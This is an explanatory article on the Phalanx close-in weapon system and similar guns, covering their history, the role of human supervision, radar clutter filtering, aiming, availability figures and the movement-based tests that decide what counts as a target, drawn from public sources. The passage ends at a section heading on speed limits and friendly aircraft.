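# Phalanx and other close-in weapon systems: how human supervision and limits on targets work in practice

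## What is a close-in weapon system, and why is it automated?

A close-in weapon system, or CIWS (pronounced "see-whiz"), is a short-range automatic gun or missile mount that defends a ship or base against attackers that have passed the outer defences. Its usual target is an anti-ship missile in the last seconds of flight. The best-known example is the American Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun that shares one mount with its own radars and computer. In automatic mode, Phalanx fires by itself at any contact that meets its threat criteria, which are measurable conditions, such as speed and approach, that distinguish targets from other contacts. An operator watches and can stop it. Crews have supervised Phalanx this way since 1980, so there are several decades of experience with a weapon that needs no command for each shot.

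### The last of several layers

On a warship with a full set of defences, a close-in gun such as Phalanx is the last to be used. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes area defence, which covers a city or a stretch of border, from point defence, which covers only the surroundings of one ship or base. Close-in weapons provide point defence. *MK 15* (2021), the U.S. Navy's public fact file on Phalanx, describes the gun as an inner layer of defence against missiles, aircraft and coastal threats that "have penetrated other fleet defenses".

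USS Mason and USS Nitze, two American destroyers in a group of ships that came under missile attack in the Red Sea in 2016, carried several other defences besides Phalanx. Influence of History's *Modern Naval Battles* (2018), a blog account of the attacks, lists them. The destroyers had two kinds of interceptor missile, the SM-2 and the shorter-ranged ESSM. They also had jammers, which send out radio signals to confuse an incoming missile's radar; Nulka decoys, which hover away from the ship and draw the missile after them; flares; and chaff, a cloud of reflective material that looks like a target on radar. Engineers call it a "hard kill" when a defence physically hits the missile and a "soft kill" when it misleads the missile's sensors.

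The third ship in the group, the converted landing ship USS Ponce, had only Phalanx, a weaker jammer, chaff and flares, and an experimental laser that her crew did not use. On a ship like that, the last layer of defense, the close-in weapon, is nearly the only one that can shoot down a missile.

The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) puts the best intercept range of Sea Sparrow, the forerunner of the ESSM, at 1.5 to 6.5 kilometres. Phalanx takes over near the lower end of that range. Its maximum effective range is 1,490 metres, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about five seconds.

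### Why the last layer runs by itself

On 21 October 1967, four months after the Six-Day War, two Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said with Soviet-built Styx missiles. Until then, according to NavWeaps's history of Phalanx, navies had designed their air defences to stop piloted aircraft. Cruise missiles were smaller and flew lower, and warships had little that could stop them. Small countries could also afford them. *Defense Acquisitions*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that by July 2000 nearly 70 nations had deployed cruise missiles launched from sea or land, and that there were more than 100 existing and projected types, with ranges of up to about 185 miles.

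Sea-skimming missiles, which fly a few metres above the water, are the hardest of these to stop in time. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimmer until it is fairly close. Once it comes over the horizon, the radar has to distinguish its echo from those of waves and, near a coast, land. Ousborne, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in 1993, warned that sea-skimmers in such cluttered waters could overburden many existing sensors. He called more automation of sensors, weapons and fire control essential to shorten reaction time.

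*An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) divides ship self-defence into three functions: detect, control and engage. On older guns, different people carried out these functions and passed the results along. The US Navy tried something similar as late as January 1973, when it put two of the Army's 20-millimetre anti-aircraft guns on the destroyer leader USS Coontz. A gunner aimed one through a sight while a shipmate gave him the range over a sound-powered telephone. A radar and a fire-control computer aimed the other. NavWeaps reports that the Navy judged neither gun an effective anti-aircraft weapon and removed both around 1977. Computer aiming was therefore not enough to make a gun effective, and the trial doesn't isolate human delay as the cause of failure. Still, a spoken range probably couldn't keep up with a target that travels 300 metres in the time it takes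 to say it.

SIPRI traces automatic air defence to the Mark 56, a system that Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed during the Second World War. It finds that the operating principle has stayed the same since then, with a radar tracking the threat and a computer directing the fire. The anti-ship missile gave navies a strong reason to automate firing as well.

### How Phalanx came about

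The US Navy worked on a missile and a gun in parallel. The missile, Sea Sparrow, was a ship-launched version of the Sparrow that fighters carried. The Navy first tested it aboard USS Bradley in February 1967, eight months before the Eilat sank, so the sinking sped up an effort that had already begun. Early versions of the missile were crude, according to the naval history site Naval Gazing, and the Navy also ordered a gun as a last-ditch defence. It wanted the weapon urgently, so it chose an existing gun, the M61 Vulcan.

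NavWeaps dates the Phalanx design to 1969. The Pomona Division of General Dynamics based it on the Army's self-propelled Vulcan anti-aircraft gun, and the Navy put a prototype on USS King in 1973. In 1975, testers mounted another on an empty hulk, the former USS Alfred A. Cunningham, and fired several kinds of missile at it. The gun destroyed every missile before it reached the ship. In 1977, a pre-production unit exceeded the Navy's maintenance and reliability requirements in operational trials on USS Bigelow. Under heavy jamming, it also picked out small missile-like targets from the clutter of nearby islands.

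Production began in 1978 with 23 systems for the US Navy and 14 for foreign buyers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* gives the same figures. The first production units were installed on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea in 1980, and from 1984 the Navy added Phalanx to noncombatant ships. Daily service was harder on the equipment than the trials had suggested. NavWeaps calls Phalanx "somewhat notorious" for maintenance problems and cites a Navy database that put its availability at 72 to 81 percent in fiscal years 1997 to 1999.

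The Falklands War of 1982 renewed concern about missiles. An Argentine Exocet fatally damaged the British destroyer HMS Sheffield, and the Center for Maritime Strategy believes this loss did more than that of the Eilat to show the world what such weapons could do. In response, the US Navy began a year of trials in November 1983 on another hulk, the former USS Stoddard, against targets that included missiles with live warheads. The Navy applied the lessons to an improved version, Block 1, in 1988. Block 1B added an infrared camera in 1999, which allowed the gun to engage small boats, helicopters and drones as well as missiles and fast aircraft. Raytheon now makes the system.

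Every version of Phalanx has needed only electrical power, cooling water and the ship's heading from its host, so a shipyard can bolt it to a supply ship that has no combat system of its own. On a ship that does have one, Phalanx gives the crew a separate fallback. NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains ships, quotes the director of the program for Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, on the value of a defence that is "reliable, available, independent".

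### Its relatives, and who has them

*Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) uses public material to describe 28 air defence systems, four of which are closely related to Phalanx. Watts and Bode warn that manufacturers and militaries keep many capabilities secret. They also warn that public accounts of automation are often vague and sometimes contradict one another, partly because the definition of autonomy is politically sensitive.

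Goalkeeper, made by the Dutch arm of the defence company Thales, fires larger, 30-millimetre rounds at 4,200 a minute. The Dutch navy tested a prototype in 1979, and customers had acquired 63 systems by 2018. Thales describes the whole process as automatic, from surveillance to destroying one target and selecting the next.

China's Type 730, also a 30-millimetre gun, entered service in 2003 and equips most of the country's front-line warships. Some analysts suspect that its designers copied Goalkeeper, while others suspect they copied a French system that never entered service. Watts and Bode found little public information about the gun's automation and assume that it resembles that of similar systems.

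SeaRAM keeps the Phalanx sensors but replaces the gun with eleven Rolling Airframe Missiles. That extends its reach to an estimated nine kilometres. The United States and Japan use it.

Development of the Russian AK-630M began in 1963, and the gun dates from 1979. One radar can direct two of its gun mounts, whereas each Phalanx carries its own radar. The catalogue's entry on the AK-630M contains a typical example of the contradictions that Watts and Bode warn about. According to one of their sources, the gun is completely automatic and needs no human supervision; according to another, an operator supervises it from a command centre. Both could be true, since an operator may still supervise a weapon that can run without supervision.

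Phalanx is the most numerous close-in weapon system, though published totals differ. NavWeaps reports about 900 systems in 22 navies by February 2007, while General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), a brochure from the gun's maker, lists over 850 for 24 nations. Because the later figure is lower, 850 to 900 is the safest estimate. SIPRI found that at least 89 countries have automatic air defences of some kind and 63 have more than one type. Those totals include long-range missile systems such as Patriot, so fewer countries presumably have close-in weapons.

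### Where the human stands

A person is "in the loop" when a weapon cannot fire until that person approves the engagement, meaning one complete attempt to destroy one target. A person is "on the loop" when the weapon, once activated, can fire without approval while that person watches and can stop it. Phalanx allows both. In manual mode, it recommends firing and the operator, who is in the loop, gives the command. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop and can order "hold fire" to stop the weapon from firing or prevent it from starting.

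SIPRI assumes that close-in weapons normally run with the human on the loop, because they are the last line of defence, but it says that information about actual practice is scarce. Watts and Bode similarly report that Phalanx works in automatic mode when its operators seem to lack the time to deliberate.

"On the loop" can also mean different amounts of human involvement. Soldiers using MANTIS, a German gun system for defending bases, assess the air situation and decide whether to activate the weapon. It then runs without them unless someone orders a rapid shutdown. Watts and Bode describe the operator's role in the French Crotale missile system as a time-limited veto. In both cases, people exercise much of their judgement before any target appears, when they decide whether to switch the system on.

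Rules of engagement govern that decision. They are a military authority's orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. They matter here because a technical description shows only what a weapon can do. For example, SIPRI reports that Aegis has a fully automatic mode, but crews reserve it for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The rules for most systems are not public, a caveat that Watts and Bode apply to their whole catalogue.

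Identification friend or foe, or IFF, is a more direct safeguard. A radio on the ship or launcher sends a coded challenge, and a friendly aircraft sends back the right reply. Despite its name, IFF can only confirm friends. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, but it may also be an airliner without the military equipment or a friendly aircraft with a broken radio. SIPRI notes that IFF is common on longer-range missile defences and uncommon on close-in weapons. According to NavWeaps, Phalanx does not use IFF, and its computer relies on how a contact moves.

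### A disputed label

People often call Phalanx "semi-autonomous", but others dispute the label. The U.S. Navy writes that Phalanx is capable of "autonomously performing" every step from searching for a target to checking that it has been destroyed. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, counts Phalanx and Goalkeeper among the early autonomous weapons. PAX uses the term for any weapon that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor inputs, without direct human approval at that moment. It also writes that air defences of this kind have raised comparatively few legal and ethical concerns. SIPRI puts such systems under a joint heading, "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous", without choosing between them.

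People who call the gun "semi-autonomous" and people who call it "autonomous" mostly agree about how it works. The first group can point to the people who switch it on, set its limits and stand ready to stop it, while the second can point out, correctly, that in automatic mode nobody picks the particular missile it fires at. The US Department of Defense's own definitions depend on whether an operator selected the target.

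## How does Phalanx carry out an engagement?

Suppose an anti-ship missile has got past a destroyer's other defences and is flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second, and Phalanx is in automatic mode. According to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, part of a US Navy training manual for the sailors who run such weapons, the system searches, detects, tracks, evaluates the threat, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed the target.

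Phalanx has two radars under the dome on top of its mount. The search radar scans the sea and sky around the ship for new contacts, and the tracking radar follows a single contact precisely enough to aim the gun at it.

### Finding a missile among the waves

The missile returns a much weaker echo than the sea beneath it. Phalanx separates the two by speed, using the Doppler effect. An object moving towards the radar raises the frequency of the echo by:

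shift = 2 × speed ÷ wavelength

Phalanx transmits in the Ku band, where the wavelength is roughly two centimetres. For a missile approaching at 300 metres a second, the Doppler shift is 2 × 300 ÷ 0.02, or 30,000 cycles a second. For a wave moving towards the ship at 3 metres a second, the shift is only 300 cycles a second.

*Coherent Data Collection Efforts in Support of Phalanx* (Rzemien and Roulette, 1997) explains how the radar distinguishes moving targets from land, sea and rain. Rzemien and Roulette worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which advised the Navy on the Phalanx radar. The radar sends out a train of pulses and records the phase of each echo, which is the point in its cycle that the radio wave has reached when it returns. Echoes from land, sea and rain come back with nearly the same phase each time, while the phase of an echo from a moving target changes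 steadily from pulse to pulse.

A processor takes a series of echoes from one distance and sorts their energy into filters, one for each rate of change from echo to echo. Unwanted echoes, which engineers call clutter, collect in the filters for the slowest rates, and the processor rejects them. It then compares the energy in the other filters with the background noise and counts an echo as a detection if it exceeds the noise by enough.

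This works even when the clutter is orders of magnitude stronger than the target. In one trial, an aircraft carried a jammer that filled the radar's receiver with noise, so the raw echoes did not reveal the aircraft's distance. After filtering, the aircraft stood out clearly at about six kilometres.

But the filters respond only to speed along the line between the radar and the target. The body of a hovering helicopter causes no Doppler shift, so the processor discards its echo along with those from the waves. The spinning rotor blades do cause a shift, and Rzemien and Roulette show that the radar can detect a hovering helicopter by its blades alone. A boat running parallel to the ship also causes little or no shift, and it has no rotor for the radar to detect.

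### False detections

The early models of sea and land echoes were too optimistic, and at sea the radar produced more false alarms than its designers had expected. Some came from sea spikes, which are strong echoes, perhaps from breaking waves, that last several seconds.

Other false detections came from large land masses. Land echoes were at least ten times stronger than the original model predicted, strong enough to push the receiver to its limit. At that limit, the receiver also suppressed the background noise, which lowered the detection threshold because the threshold depends on the measured noise. When the receiver suddenly recovered, ordinary noise could cross the lowered threshold and register as a target. The Laboratory's recordings helped the manufacturer adjust the receiver to keep the noise level constant.

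In 1995, on a ship in the Arabian Gulf with one Phalanx mount facing each side, false detections rose significantly when both mounts were transmitting. On one day when the sea was completely smooth, there were none. Rzemien and Roulette found that pulses from one radar were slightly altering the sea echoes that the other received. The two radars' pulses lined up in time at intervals that made the filters register movement. The Laboratory proposed changing the pulse spacing slightly, and the change passed tests on other ships.

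The computer evaluates each contact against its threat criteria before the gun fires. A false detection, such as a breaking wave, must meet those criteria before the gun will fire at it.

### Handover to the tracking radar

Once a contact qualifies as a threat, the mount turns towards it. The Block 1B mount turns at about 115 degrees a second, according to NavWeaps. A quarter turn therefore takes about one second, including the time to speed up and slow down, and the missile travels 300 metres in that time.

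The tracking radar now has to keep its beam centred on the missile. If the missile drifts off centre, its echo weakens by the same amount whichever way it has gone. A tracking radar therefore needs to sense direction as well as strength, according to a naval weapons textbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Phalanx uses a method called monopulse, which compares the echo of a single pulse in several slightly different directions to work out which way to move the beam. The radar also measures distance and speed, so the computer has a continuous record of where the missile is and how it is moving.

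### Aiming at a point that the missile has not reached

A 20-millimetre round leaves the barrel at 1,113 metres a second, by NavWeaps's figure. At a steady 1,100 metres a second, it needs about 1.4 seconds to cover 1,500 metres:

1,500 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 1.4 seconds

During that time, the missile travels about 400 metres:

300 × 1.4 ≈ 400 metres

To hit a missile at 1,500 metres, the gun has to fire when the missile is still about 1,900 metres away. The computer uses the missile's position and velocity to predict where the rounds will meet it, and aims the gun there.

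If the missile is flying straight at the gun, the 400 metres it travels while the rounds are in the air lie along the line of fire, so the barrel doesn't have to point ahead of it. The computer still needs the flight time, because gravity pulls the rounds down about 9 metres in 1.4 seconds and the gun has to aim high to compensate. If the missile is crossing in front of the gun towards another ship, the barrel has to point about 15 degrees ahead of it.

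The calculation ignores air resistance, which can make the flight time much longer. NavWeaps reports that one of the explosive rounds used on land takes 3.69 seconds to travel 2,000 metres, about twice as long as it would at a steady 1,100 metres a second. The narrow, dense projectile fired at sea probably loses speed more slowly, but its real flight time is still longer than the calculated 1.4 seconds.

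The prediction also assumes that the missile will not change course while the rounds are in the air. A missile that accelerates sideways at 1 g, the acceleration of a falling object, will be about 9 metres from the predicted point after 1.4 seconds. That is enough for the rounds to miss, and they must hit the missile directly because they carry no explosive.

### Closed-loop spotting

Even a shot based on a perfect prediction can miss, because no gun is perfectly aligned with its radar. *Predicted-corrected projectile control system*, a US patent for a different weapon, describes a similar error when one radar follows the target and another follows the projectile. A difference of 2 mils between the radars (2 metres sideways for every kilometre of distance) produces a miss of about 10 metres at 5 kilometres. At 1,500 metres, the same difference produces a miss of 3 metres.

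Gunners have long dealt with such errors by watching where their shots go and adjusting the aim, which they call spotting. Phalanx does this by radar. According to FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, the system follows both the incoming target and the stream of outgoing rounds, and corrects its aim from what it measures. The loop has four steps:

1. Measure the direction of the missile.
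2. Measure the direction of the rounds.
3. Calculate the gap between them.
4. Move the aim to close the gap, and measure again.

If the rounds are passing 3 metres to the left of the missile at 1,500 metres, the gun moves 2 mils to the right. The same radar measures the positions of the rounds and the missile, so an error in its alignment shifts both readings equally and cancels out when the computer subtracts one from the other. The correction works much the same whether wind or a badly aligned barrel caused the miss.

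However, the rounds' flight time limits how quickly the loop can correct the aim. At 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, the gun fires about 100 rounds before the first has travelled 1,500 metres. FAS lists bursts of 60 or 100 rounds as well as continuous fire. If the radar measures the rounds only when they are close to the missile, a 100-round burst at this distance will be over before the first correction. The radar could measure them earlier in their flight, but it would then have to project the rest of their path. The delay shrinks as the missile gets nearer, to less than half a second at 500 metres.

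Spotting can't remove random scatter, which sends each round in a slightly different direction. To reduce this scatter, Block 1B has barrels that are 46 centimetres longer and much thicker, with a brace and a muzzle restraint to hold them steady.

### The gun and its ammunition

The U.S. Navy's fact file gives the gun's rate of fire as 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft and 3,000 against small boats and similar threats. According to NavWeaps, the early gun drives took up to half a second to reach full speed, and the missile in this example would travel another 150 metres in that time.

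Each round holds a solid metal penetrator, narrower than the barrel, inside a light plastic sleeve called a sabot. The sleeve lets the gun fire the penetrator at high speed and then falls away. The first penetrators were depleted uranium, but in 1988 the Navy switched to tungsten to reduce crews' exposure to radiation and the effect on the environment. A later round, the Mark 244, has a penetrator 48 percent heavier, according to General Dynamics figures in *Navy Overhauls Phalanx Ship Defense Weapon* (2013). The extra weight increases the round's effective range. The added weight also shifted the round's centre of gravity, and NavWeaps reports that this caused the feed mechanism to dent cartridge cases and jam more often.

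A full magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for 21 seconds of fire at the higher rate, or about fifteen bursts of 100 rounds. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes this as enough for several engagements. Reloading took two sailors 10 to 30 minutes on Block 0 and takes less than five on Block 1, which is still far too long to help during an attack.

### When to stop

The computer has to determine when the missile has been destroyed. If it stops the gun too early, the missile gets through, but firing for too long wastes ammunition and leaves less time to engage a second missile.

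The Navy calls this step kill assessment, but its public fact file doesn't give the test for a kill. Presumably the tracking radar detects that the target has suddenly changed speed or path, or has broken into several pieces. According to NavWeaps, Block 1 changed the rule for ceasing fire so that burst length matches the type of target. This saves ammunition and lets the gun engage more targets.

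A destroyed missile may still be dangerous because its wreckage keeps moving. At 300 metres a second, pieces that start 500 metres away could reach the ship in less than two seconds.

The system then resumes searching or moves on to the next threat. According to NavWeaps, Block 1 in automatic mode ranks the first six threats it detects by priority.

### How far away does all this happen?

There is no official public figure for Phalanx's range. The U.S. Navy's fact file omits it, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists it as "Classified". The unofficial figures in circulation appear to conflict.

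| Distance | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9,100 m | Block 1 ranks threats | NavWeaps, unofficial |
| 3,600 m | Block 1 engages | NavWeaps, unofficial |
| 1,490 m | Maximum effective range | NavWeaps, unofficial |
| 5,500 m | Range of a round with the barrel raised to 45 degrees | NavWeaps, unofficial |
| None given | Navy fact file | U.S. Navy, official |

The second and third figures are hard to reconcile. If the gun opened fire at 3,600 metres on a missile flying at 300 metres a second, the first rounds would meet it at about 2,800 metres, nearly twice the maximum effective range. "Engage" therefore probably covers more than shooting.

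The tracking radar may take over at around that distance, and the gun may fire its first shot when the missile is about 1,900 metres away. To hit a faster missile at the same place, the gun would have to fire when the missile was farther away, at about 2,300 metres for one travelling at 600 metres a second.

### What each version changed

The Navy calls major Phalanx upgrades "blocks" and the smaller steps within them "baselines". The dates below come from *Optimizing Phalanx Weapon System Life-Cycle Support* (Apte, 2004), a Naval Postgraduate School study, and the descriptions of most of the changes come from GAO.

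| Version | Year | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | 1980 | Original system: 3,000 rounds a minute, 980-round magazine |
| Block 1, Baseline 0 | 1988 | Search at steeper angles to find diving missiles; larger magazine |
| Block 1, Baseline 1 | 1991 | Air-driven gun firing 4,500 rounds a minute; more sensitive search radar |
| Block 1, Baseline 2 | 1992 | Better reliability; muzzle restraint to reduce scatter |
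| Block 1A | 1996 | New computer; better performance against manoeuvring missiles |
| Block 1B | 1999 | Infrared camera; small boats and slow aircraft become targets |

Block 1B's infrared camera forms an image from heat, so it can show a boat or a hovering helicopter that the Doppler filters would reject. A video tracker keeps the camera on the target. The camera also helps against missiles because it measures their direction more accurately than the radar does.

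Against boats, a person gives the command to fire. Rzemien and Roulette describe early trials in which the camera aimed the gun and the operator started the firing. The search radar adequately detected both test boats, a 12-metre attack boat and a 4-metre inflatable. But the trials didn't fully settle how many false alarms the radar would produce, and Rzemien and Roulette warned that the Navy would have to consider this before making surface tracking automatic. A U.S. Navy fact file archived in 2004 still describes Block 1B as automatic against missiles and aircraft but as a "man-in-the-loop system" for small craft, helicopters and surface mines. RTX, Raytheon's parent company, says the control stations let operators identify targets visually before an engagement.

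Block 1B has its own baselines, which are easy to confuse with Block 1's. Its Baseline 2 replaced ageing analogue radar parts with digital ones. Officials quoted in *Navy Overhauls Phalanx Ship Defense Weapon* said the new radar detects targets better, including those closer to the water, and needs less maintenance. Warrior Maven's *Navy CIWS Can Now Hit Surface Small Boats* reports that the Navy planned to have it on every Phalanx by fiscal year 2019, at an average of $931,000 per radar kit. Upgrades to Block 1B continued, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *RTX Raytheon to upgrade shipboard air defense gun with infrared sensors* reports a $205.1 million order in 2025 for further conversions and overhauls.

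### Fixed rules rather than machine learning

According to public descriptions of Phalanx, engineers choose the filters, thresholds and equations, and the computer applies them to each contact. This approach is older than machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples. Neither the Navy's fact file nor its training manual mentions a learned component.

In closed-loop spotting, Phalanx measures its misses and uses them to correct the gun's aim. This isn't learning, because the rule that turns a miss into a correction stays the same. When the radar produced false alarms in the Arabian Gulf, it was engineers who recorded the data, worked out the cause and proposed a new pulse spacing.

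Fixed rules are easier to inspect and test than learned ones, but a crew still may not be able to predict what the system will do. The two mounts in the Gulf each followed their rules, yet together they produced detections of objects that didn't exist, and an operator watching the display could hardly have worked out why.

### How often is it working?

A supervisor in automatic mode also depends on the weapon working when the missile arrives. The Navy measures this as operational availability, the share of time a system is ready for use. Its standard for the fleet was 80 percent when GAO examined ship defences in 2000, and most versions of Phalanx fell short in most years.

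| Version | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | 71% | 82% | 68% |
| Block 1, Baseline 0 | 80% | 78% | 81% |
| Block 1, Baselines 1 and 2, and Block 1A | 72% | 77% | 73% |

These are fiscal years. NavWeaps attributes the figures to Block 1B, but GAO covered only the older Block 1 and Block 1A. GAO lists late overhauls, hydraulic faults, missing spare parts and inexperienced crews among the causes.

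Apte gives later figures for defence against aircraft and missiles: 75 percent in fiscal year 2001, 65 percent in 2002 and 81 percent in 2003. She calculates availability as:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time + logistic delay)

All three times are averages, and logistic delay includes waiting for parts or outside help. The formula explains why availability dropped by ten percentage points in 2002 even though the weapon was breaking down less often. The time between failures rose from 561 hours to 649, but the logistic delay rose from 136 hours to 220.

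Crews' requests for technical assistance also rose, from about 0.3 per system in 1997 to at least 0.95 in 2003. Apte suggests that the delays came partly from a lack of trained people on board and partly from the difficulty of stocking parts for six baselines across 308 mounts.

If a ship has two mounts, each available 75 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, both would be ready about 56 percent of the time and at least one about 94 percent of the time, though it might not be the one facing the missile. All these figures predate the Baseline 2 radar, which the Navy bought partly to improve reliability, so they don't measure how dependable Phalanx is today.

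## How does Phalanx decide what counts as a target?

Phalanx's computer picks targets by how they move. NavWeaps, in an article by a former US Navy sailor, lists three tests that a contact must pass:

- Approach test: the contact is getting closer to the ship. The computer discards anything that is moving away.
- Turn test: the contact could manoeuvre to hit the ship, given its heading and speed.
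- Speed test: the contact's speed lies between a minimum and a maximum, both of which the operator can adjust.

The Navy has not published the algorithm, so the list of three tests may be incomplete. FAS describes the targets as incoming anti-ship missiles and "high-speed, low-level" aircraft. "Incoming" and "high-speed" match the approach and speed tests. "Low-level" matches none of the three, so Phalanx may also test for height, or FAS may just be describing the usual attacker.

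The computer starts applying the tests well before the gun can fire. According to NavWeaps, the search radar picks up a contact at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres), and the computer ranks threats at half that distance. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes about 31 seconds to travel between the two points. A sea-skimming missile may not come over the horizon until it is much closer, which leaves less time.

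The computer needs some of that time to work out the contact's course. The search antenna turns 90 times a minute, so the radar measures the contact's position every two-thirds of a second. Suppose a contact is 5,000 metres away and flying at 250 metres a second, and the radar's measurement of its sideways movement is off by 20 metres. With only two position measurements, the computer's estimate of the course will be off by about 7 degrees, and its estimate of where the contact will pass the ship by about 600 metres. Over 4 seconds of tracking, the same error shifts the course by only about 1 degree and the passing point by about 100 metres. Georgia Institute of Technology's *Fire Control Requirement for EX 83*, a 1976–77 study of a rival 30-millimetre gun, allowed 3 to 5 seconds for assessing a threat.

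### The tests as a rule

The rule below is an illustration, and the real calculation may be quite different. Let r be the contact's position relative to the ship and v its velocity relative to the ship. If the contact keeps flying straight, it will miss the ship by:

d = |r × v| ÷ |v|

This is the contact's distance multiplied by the sine of the angle between its course and the line to the ship. Take a contact 5,000 metres away, flying at 250 metres a second on a course 10 degrees off that line:

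d = 5,000 × sin 10° ≈ 870 metres

That would be a clear miss, but the contact can still turn. The gentlest steady turn that brings it to the ship follows a circle with a radius of about 14,400 metres. The sideways acceleration needed to stay on that circle is:

2 × speed² × d ÷ distance² = 2 × 250² × 870 ÷ 5,000² ≈ 4.4 metres per second²

That is a little under half a g, less than a car produces when braking hard. Any anti-ship missile could manage it, so the contact still counts as a threat.

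The miss distance doesn't show whether a contact is coming or going. An aircraft flying directly away from the ship also has a d of zero, because its course, extended backwards, runs through the ship. The approach test therefore needs a condition of its own. The complete rule treats a contact as a threat if all three of these are true:

1. r · v < 0 (the contact is getting closer)
2. 2|v|²d ÷ |r|² ≤ the sharpest turn the rule allows for
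3. minimum speed ≤ |v| ≤ maximum speed

An aircraft that has flown past the ship fails the first condition, but it will meet it again if it turns back.

### How sharp a turn to allow for

The turn test depends on an assumption about how sharply the contact can turn. Georgia Institute of Technology's study assumed that a missile could turn at 15 g and an attack aircraft at 5 g. As the contact in the example flies on, d stays at 870 metres while the distance to the ship shrinks, so the contact would need a sharper turn to hit the ship. At 2,000 metres it would need nearly 3 g. A rule that allowed for 5 g would stop treating the contact as a threat at about 1,500 metres, while one that allowed for 15 g would keep treating it as a threat until it had passed the ship.

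The study explains the geometry with a circle. A missile that turns as tightly as it can flies around a circle whose diameter is:

2 × speed² ÷ acceleration

The missile cannot hit a ship that lies inside that circle. The study's missile flies at 1,160 metres a second, three and a half times the speed of sound, and even turning at 15 g its circle is 18.3 kilometres across. By the same calculation, a contact flying at 250 metres a second has a circle only 850 metres across.

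The turn test therefore excludes many fast contacts but very few slow ones. At 5,000 metres, the study's missile could hit the ship only if its course was within about 16 degrees of the line to the ship, while the slower contact could hit it on any approaching course. For most aircraft, Phalanx has to rely almost entirely on the approach and speed tests to exclude them.

A stricter rule that counted only contacts already heading for the ship would exclude more friendly aircraft, but it would also exclude missiles that weave on their way in. The study models a missile that swings up to about 45 degrees off the line to the ship before it turns back. At that angle and 5,000 metres from the ship, a missile has a predicted miss distance of more than 3,500 metres.

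A missile predicted to miss the gun by tens of metres could still hit the ship, according to the Georgia Institute of Technology, which used 50 metres in its calculations.

### Five contacts

Suppose an operator sets the minimum speed at 100 metres a second and the maximum at 1,000, and the rule allows for turns of up to 15 g. These limits and the five contacts below are invented. All five contacts are approaching the ship.

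| Contact | Distance | Speed | Predicted miss | Turn needed | Passes all three tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile | 5,000 m | 300 m/s | 0 m | None | Yes |
| Slow helicopter | 3,000 m | 40 m/s | 0 m | None | No, too slow |
| Friendly jet returning to its carrier | 5,000 m | 180 m/s | 250 m | 0.07 g | Yes |
| High airliner | 12,000 m | 240 m/s | 10,000 m | 0.8 g | Yes |
| Falling wreckage | 800 m | 150 m/s | 250 m | 1.8 g | Yes |

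The rule correctly picks out the missile, but it would ignore the much faster one in the Georgia Institute of Technology study, whose speed of 1,160 metres a second is above the maximum. NavWeaps doesn't explain why Phalanx has a maximum speed for targets. One plausible reason is that radar errors can produce contacts with impossibly high speeds.

The helicopter is flying straight at the ship and fails only because it is too slow. An enemy helicopter or a slow attack drone would fail for the same reason. Lowering the minimum speed to 30 metres a second would make the drone a target, but it would also make the friendly helicopter one. This is presumably one reason Block 1B relies on a camera and an operator for slow aircraft.

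The friendly jet meets every criterion for a target when the gun is on the carrier and the jet is due to fly 250 metres overhead. Moving the gun to an escort ship would make little difference. If the jet were due to pass 1,000 metres from the escort, it would still count as a threat, because a turn of about a quarter of a g would bring it to the ship. If it slowed to 70 metres a second to land, it would fall below the minimum speed and stop being a target.

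The airliner also passes all three tests, because a turn of 0.8 g would point it at the ship. It is safe because its height keeps it at least 10,000 metres away, and the gun's rounds travel at most 5,500 metres. But an airliner descending towards a coastal airport, at a height of 3,000 metres and a speed of 130 metres a second, could pass the tests and come within the 3,600 metres at which, according to NavWeaps, Phalanx engages.

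Phalanx mounts sometimes track airliners. In *Sailors Talk to Phalanx CIWS as It Targets a 737*, Rogoway describes a gun turning to follow a Boeing 737 overhead. The movement alone doesn't mean the gun was about to fire, because in manual mode a human still has to give the command.

The wreckage qualifies as a target because the rule allows for a 15 g turn, although the wreckage can't steer. The kill check should stop the gun in this case. According to NavWeaps, Phalanx counts a target as destroyed if it disappears from the radar, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as its airframe breaks up. A damaged target that keeps coming in one piece might meet neither condition. It would then remain a target until it hit the water or air resistance slowed it below the minimum speed.

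### Behaviour and identity

The illustrative rule has only two inputs, position and velocity, so it gives the same result for a friendly jet and an enemy jet when those inputs match. Better radar would measure position and velocity more precisely, but it would not show which side a jet is on.

The tests define a target class, meaning every object that fits a description, whether or not a human knows it is there. US policy distinguishes this from a specific target group, which is a discrete group of potential targets, such as one particular formation of tanks. An operator who sets the speed limits changes the description, which can greatly affect what the gun fires at, but does not choose a particular missile or aircraft.

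In the open ocean, with no friendly aircraft nearby, behaviour may be a good enough guide, because few harmless objects fly fast and low towards a warship. The same criteria are much riskier in a crowded area or near a carrier, where friendly jets regularly fly towards ships. The three tests don't account for nearby traffic, which heavily affects how often the gun would pick a wrong target.

### Can the speed limits keep friendly aircraft out?

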